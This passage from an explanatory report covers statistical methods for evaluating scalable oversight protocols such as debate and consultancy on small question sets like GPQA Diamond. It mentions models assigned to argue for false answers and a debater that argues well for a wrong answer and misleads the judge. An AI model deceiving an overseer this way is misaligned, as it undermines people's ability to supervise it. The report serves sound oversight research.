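| 4 | 70% | 90% |
| Average probability | 57.5% | 73.3% |
| Correct if the judge picks the likelier option | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

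Accuracy is the same under both protocols and no question is discordant, but the average probability rose by about 16 points.

When a language model answers in its first word, researchers can read the probability of each option directly from the model. According to Miller, this removes all answer-sampling noise. That noise is two-thirds of the variance in the earlier example of evenly spread questions. Question-sampling noise and run-to-run variation in the debaters' arguments remain. The method fails for a judge that reasons before answering, because the final probability depends on the reasoning it happened to write. Miller recommends repeated answers in that case.

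Averaging the probabilities judges give to the correct answer rewards overconfidence. A judge who is 70% sure and says so scores 0.58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but would score 0.70 by claiming certainty. The Brier score avoids this by penalising the squared distance from the truth. The judge's average penalty is then 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. A team that wants to know whether debate informs judges, and doesn't just make them more confident, should use the Brier score or a similar rule.

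Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use probabilities to measure how much a protocol favours honesty. They run the protocol twice on each question, once with the stronger model arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. The agent score difference compares how far the judge believes the model in the two runs:

agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false

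If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. Sudhir and colleagues prefer this measure to judge accuracy because today's models mostly choose to argue for the truth, so a judge who believed everything would score well on accuracy without providing any oversight.

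Their experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a Brier version of the measure, direct answering scored 1.24, the two versions of debate with simultaneous arguments scored 1.38 and 1.42, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The scores for direct answering and debate correspond to the judge giving the correct answer an average probability of 81% without help and about 85% after a debate. The judge's own Brier score also improved, so the gain was not just greater confidence. But a gain of 4 percentage points is small for 100 questions. If it varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the gain would not be statistically significant. Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment a demonstration and ask for larger ones.

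### Sharing information across question sets

Results on one set of questions can make estimates for another more precise if the two are similar. Bowyer and colleagues use a hierarchical model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy, and these accuracies vary around a common average θ. A number d describes how similar the groups are. If θ and d are known, the estimate for a group with k correct answers out of n is:

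estimated accuracy = (dθ + k) / (d + n)

The model in effect adds d imaginary questions, answered correctly at the average rate. Suppose a judge gets 16 of GPQA Diamond's 19 biology questions right (84%) and the overall average is 70%. With d = 20, the estimate for biology is 77%, and its standard error falls from 8.4 points to 6.7. With d = 200, the biology answers barely affect the estimate, which is 71%.

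The method assumes that nothing known in advance sets one group apart from the others. This is doubtful for the subjects in Diamond, because OpenAI's o1 scored over 20 points higher in physics than in biology or chemistry. Three subjects are also too few to estimate d well. The assumption can also fail when researchers use results from one task to help estimate the benefit of debate on another. If debate helps with school mathematics but not with graduate science, a hierarchical model will pull the estimate for graduate science upwards.

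NIST's *New Report* describes a related method, the generalised linear mixed model. A simple version sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST's researchers fitted such models to the answers of 22 language models on Diamond and two other benchmarks. On Diamond, this method gave similar estimates to averaging repeated runs, with narrower intervals for accuracy on new questions. The extra precision depends on the extra assumptions, which researchers can only partly check against the data.

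A team can also use mixed-effects models to decide whether to pay for more questions or more runs. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Scores on the table-reading task varied more from question to question, so new questions would help more there. On the logical fallacies task, the models were less consistent when they repeated the same question, so more runs would help more.

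### Correcting cheap labels with a few expert ones

Many questions have answers that no expert has verified, such as the writer's own key or a strong model's answer. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, a small set of trusted labels gives a noisy estimate, while a large set of cheap ones gives a biased estimate. Prediction-powered inference combines them. The team scores the judge against cheap keys on N questions, then uses n expert-checked questions to measure how far the cheap keys are off:

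estimate = average cheap score on the N questions + average of (expert score − cheap score) on the n questions

Suppose a judge's answers match the writers' keys on 78% of 2,000 unchecked questions. On 198 expert-checked questions from the same collection, the judge gets 147 right by the writers' keys but 139 by the experts'. The writers' keys therefore overstate the judge's accuracy by 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 74%. If the two keys score the judge differently on 24 of the 198 questions, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.3 for an estimate from the expert-checked questions alone.

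Giving the cheap scores less weight can reduce the standard error further. The best weight is about two-thirds, which gives an estimate of 72.7% with a standard error of 2.4 points. Without the cheap scores, it would take about 360 expert-checked questions to get a standard error that small.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the effective number of expert-checked questions by more than

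1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between cheap and expert scores. In the example, ρ is 0.70 and the limit is just under 2, even with unlimited cheap labels.

A model's labels can agree with human labels often but correlate with them only weakly. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences between chatbot answers with people's preferences. The two agreed 68% of the time, but their correlation was only 0.18, so adding the model's labels could help at most as much as collecting 3% more human labels.

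The gain is smallest for the most capable systems. If a model and a cheap labeller each get 90% of two-option questions right, and their errors are independent, then on 100 questions the labeller marks 18 of the model's answers wrong, but nine of those are the labeller's mistakes. This limits the gain to a factor of 1.6. Dorner and colleagues prove that the limit never exceeds 2 when the cheap labels agree with the true scores no more often than the evaluated system is right. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the limit exceeded 2 only when leading models labelled a much weaker model's answers. Allowing the labeller to state probabilities helped somewhat, but the limit stayed below 2 for a system stronger than the labeller.

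Without the correction, cheap labels can even reverse a ranking. This happens when several systems are right wherever the labeller is right and differ only in how many of the labeller's mistakes they avoid. Scoring them against the labeller's answers counts each avoided mistake as an error, so the best system comes last.

Oversight experiments have an advantage here because the judge is weak. If the labeller makes one-fifth as many mistakes as the judge, the theoretical limit rises from 2 to 10. Much of that advantage could disappear if the labeller is also one of the debaters, or a model similar to one. If a debater believes a wrong answer and argues for it well, the judge may accept it, and the labeller's answer key will mark it as correct.

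The correction also works for the paired difference between two protocols. If the cheap key is wrong on a two-option question where the protocols disagree, the difference changes sign, so ρ is about 1 − 2e, where e is the cheap key's error rate on such questions. Doubling the effective number of questions requires an error rate below about 15%. At an error rate of 26%, the effective number increases by at most 30%. Protocols tend to disagree on hard questions, where cheap keys are probably least reliable.

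*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the method on GPQA with expert labels for 5% of the questions. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking (interval 0.45 to 0.89). The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time, but that figure is too uncertain to show that the intervals were too narrow.

The expert-checked questions must be a random sample of the whole collection. Diamond cannot serve as that sample for the full GPQA collection, because its questions were chosen partly for the reliability of their answer keys. The method also saves little if the team has to pay for the unchecked questions. At about $50 each for the writer's time, the 2,000 unchecked questions in the example would cost about $100,000. They add as much precision as 161 expert-checked questions, which would cost about $35,000 at GPQA's price per collected question. Prediction-powered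 inference is therefore most useful when a large collection already exists.

### Choosing a small informative subset

Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, describes each question by its difficulty b and its discrimination a, or how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A candidate with ability θ answers correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

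Questions that nearly everyone or nearly no one gets right provide little information about ability. With enough past answers, researchers can estimate how well each question separates stronger from weaker respondents (a) and how difficult it is (b), then pick a small set of informative questions.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used this theory along with a method that groups questions by which models answered them correctly. They estimated models' full MMLU scores from 100 of its 14,000 questions, with an average error below 2 points. For a model with 70% accuracy, a random sample of 100 questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points.

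Selecting a subset reduces the cost of running models but not the cost of validation, since someone still has to write and label all 14,000 questions. The subset also can't provide more evidence about performance on new questions than the full set does. For example, using 50 of Diamond's 198 questions would make each experiment cheaper, but it wouldn't provide more evidence than using all 198.

A subset that reproduces old models' scores may also misjudge a new protocol, because those scores show which questions are hard for similar models but not which ones become easier after a debate. Suppose one question represents a group of ten that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together. Debate might help the judge on that question because the false answer contains an error that is easy to point out, but help on only three of the other nine. The subset would then count an improvement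 on all ten questions when debate had helped on only four.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with at least 84 models. Each method could use a new model's answers to at most 50 questions. When the new models resembled the old ones, the best version of item response theory reduced the average error by 30% compared with simply averaging a random sample. But a regression on randomly chosen questions reduced it by 37%, so choosing the questions carefully mattered little.

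When the new models were better than all the old ones, most methods did no better than the plain average. The exception, a relative of prediction-powered inference, beat it consistently but modestly. This method uses the old models' answers to predict the new model's score on each question the new model did not answer, then corrects the predictions using the questions it did answer. A new oversight protocol resembles this harder case, because it is meant to let a judge answer questions that similar judges could not.

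Selection is even harder when answers vary a lot from run to run. Wang argues that a small number of questions cannot give a reliable signal in that case, and cites two studies in which item response theory worked poorly for language models. Question writers' ratings are not a good substitute, because NIST found that on Diamond they were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

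Other methods try to predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses the model's answers to other tasks and other models' answers to the target task. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) studies which benchmarks are hard to predict from others. A newly designed protocol has no earlier results to predict from.

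### More questions or better-checked ones

Strict checking leaves fewer questions but also fewer wrong answer keys. If a fraction e of the keys are wrong, the measured difference between protocols is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so n questions give about as much evidence as n(1 − 2e)² questions with perfect keys. The table compares the three GPQA sets. Its last column instead uses 1 − 4e/3, the factor for a randomly chosen alternative.

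| Set | Questions | Wrong keys | Worth if the other option is always right | Worth if the other option is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 546 | 26% | 126 | 233 |
| Main | 448 | 15% | 220 | 287 |
| Diamond | 198 | 5% | 160 | 172 |

Main ranks first in both columns, but Diamond and the full collection swap places. The 5% and 15% error rates are assumptions, and the 26% is Rein's upper bound on flawed questions, some of which still have a usable key. Assuming the other option is always right when the key is wrong, the full collection is worth more than Diamond if its error rate is below 23%, and more than Main if it is below 18%.

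The assumed rates of wrong keys are also hard to reconcile. They imply 142 wrong keys in the full collection and 67 in Main, so about three-quarters of the 98 questions excluded from Main would have wrong keys. If only half of them did, Main would have a 21% rate and be worth 153 questions, slightly fewer than Diamond, so Main's lead is uncertain.

A team comparing two classifiers on a fixed labelling budget can collect one label for each of many examples, or collect several labels for each of fewer examples and take a majority vote. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that single labels are better when there are two possible labels and the budget is large enough. For example, if each label is right 85% of the time, a majority of three is right 94% of the time. With 300 labels, labelling 100 examples three times each is then equivalent to having 77 perfectly labelled examples,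 while labelling 300 examples once each is equivalent to having 147.

Dorner and Hardt list exceptions to their result, and one applies to expert questions because the result requires examples that cost almost nothing. At GPQA's rates, two expert checks take as long as writing the question, so adding them halves the number of questions a team can afford instead of cutting it to a third. At those rates, a majority vote is better if individual labels are right less than about 71% of the time. GPQA's writers were probably right more often than that, though its multiple-choice questions don't fit the theorem exactly.

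The result also doesn't apply to training. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared ways to spend a budget on training labels when good labels cost $1 each and weak ones cost $0.10. Using only weak labels was best for budgets up to $64, and using only good labels was best above $1,024.

Besides having key errors, unfiltered questions may fail to separate experts from non-experts, and a protocol has nothing to add when non-experts can already answer a question. In the earlier example with three kinds of question, filtering widened the true gap between experts and non-experts from 31 points to 46. If debate closes the same share of the gap on both sets, its measured gain is proportionally larger on the filtered questions. The 546 unfiltered questions would then give as much evidence as about 248 filtered ones (546 × (31/46)²), which is still more than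 the 198 in Diamond. Diamond would be the better choice only if filtering widened the gap to more than 51 points.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what the result means. If judges can nearly answer the questions alone, even a precisely measured gain is poor evidence that a protocol would help them supervise work beyond their ability.

If the judge is a model, a team can meet this objection cheaply by running the judge several times without help, dropping the questions it usually gets right, and measuring the baseline in new runs so that the selection doesn't bias it. This screening replaces the non-expert validations, which took half of the paid time in Rein's breakdown. But it raises the share of wrong answer keys, as the similar requirement for Humanity's Last Exam probably did. The team should therefore screen first and spend its expert hours on the questions that remain.

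### What a protocol study should report

NIST has drafted voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they cover the choice of benchmark, the running of the evaluation, and the analysis and reporting of results. For a comparison of oversight protocols on a small set, a short table can hold most of what readers need. This one describes a hypothetical study:

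| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions at the start | 448 |
| Left after dropping those the judge usually answers alone | 210 |
| Left after dropping unfinished debates | 200 (the judge got 7 of the 10 lost questions right without help) |
| Share of discordant questions expected from a pilot | 20% |
| Minimum detectable difference | 8.9 points |
| Main test, chosen in advance | Debate against direct answering, mid-p McNemar test at 5% |
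| Other comparisons | 6, all exploratory |
| Only debate right | 28 questions |
| Only direct answering right | 12 questions |
| Gain from debate | +8.0 points (95% interval +1.9 to +14.1), p = 0.012 |

The team should write a plan that states the minimum detectable difference and the main test before seeing any results. If the questions come in related groups, Miller recommends reporting the number of groups as well.

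Publishing the score on every question under each protocol would let others check the analysis or combine it with later experiments. Wang recommends including several answers per question, so that readers can separate variation between answers to the same question from variation between questions. Dorner and Hardt recommend releasing every annotator's label, privacy permitting, not only the final answer key. Readers could then apply a stricter or looser filter and see whether the result holds.

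The number of questions left after each filter can change the conclusion. In the hypothetical study, direct answering was right on seven of the ten questions with unfinished debates. If a team counted all ten as failures of debate, the number of questions that only direct answering got right would rise from 12 to 19. Debate's gain over direct answering would fall from 8.0 points to 4.3 and would no longer be statistically significant.
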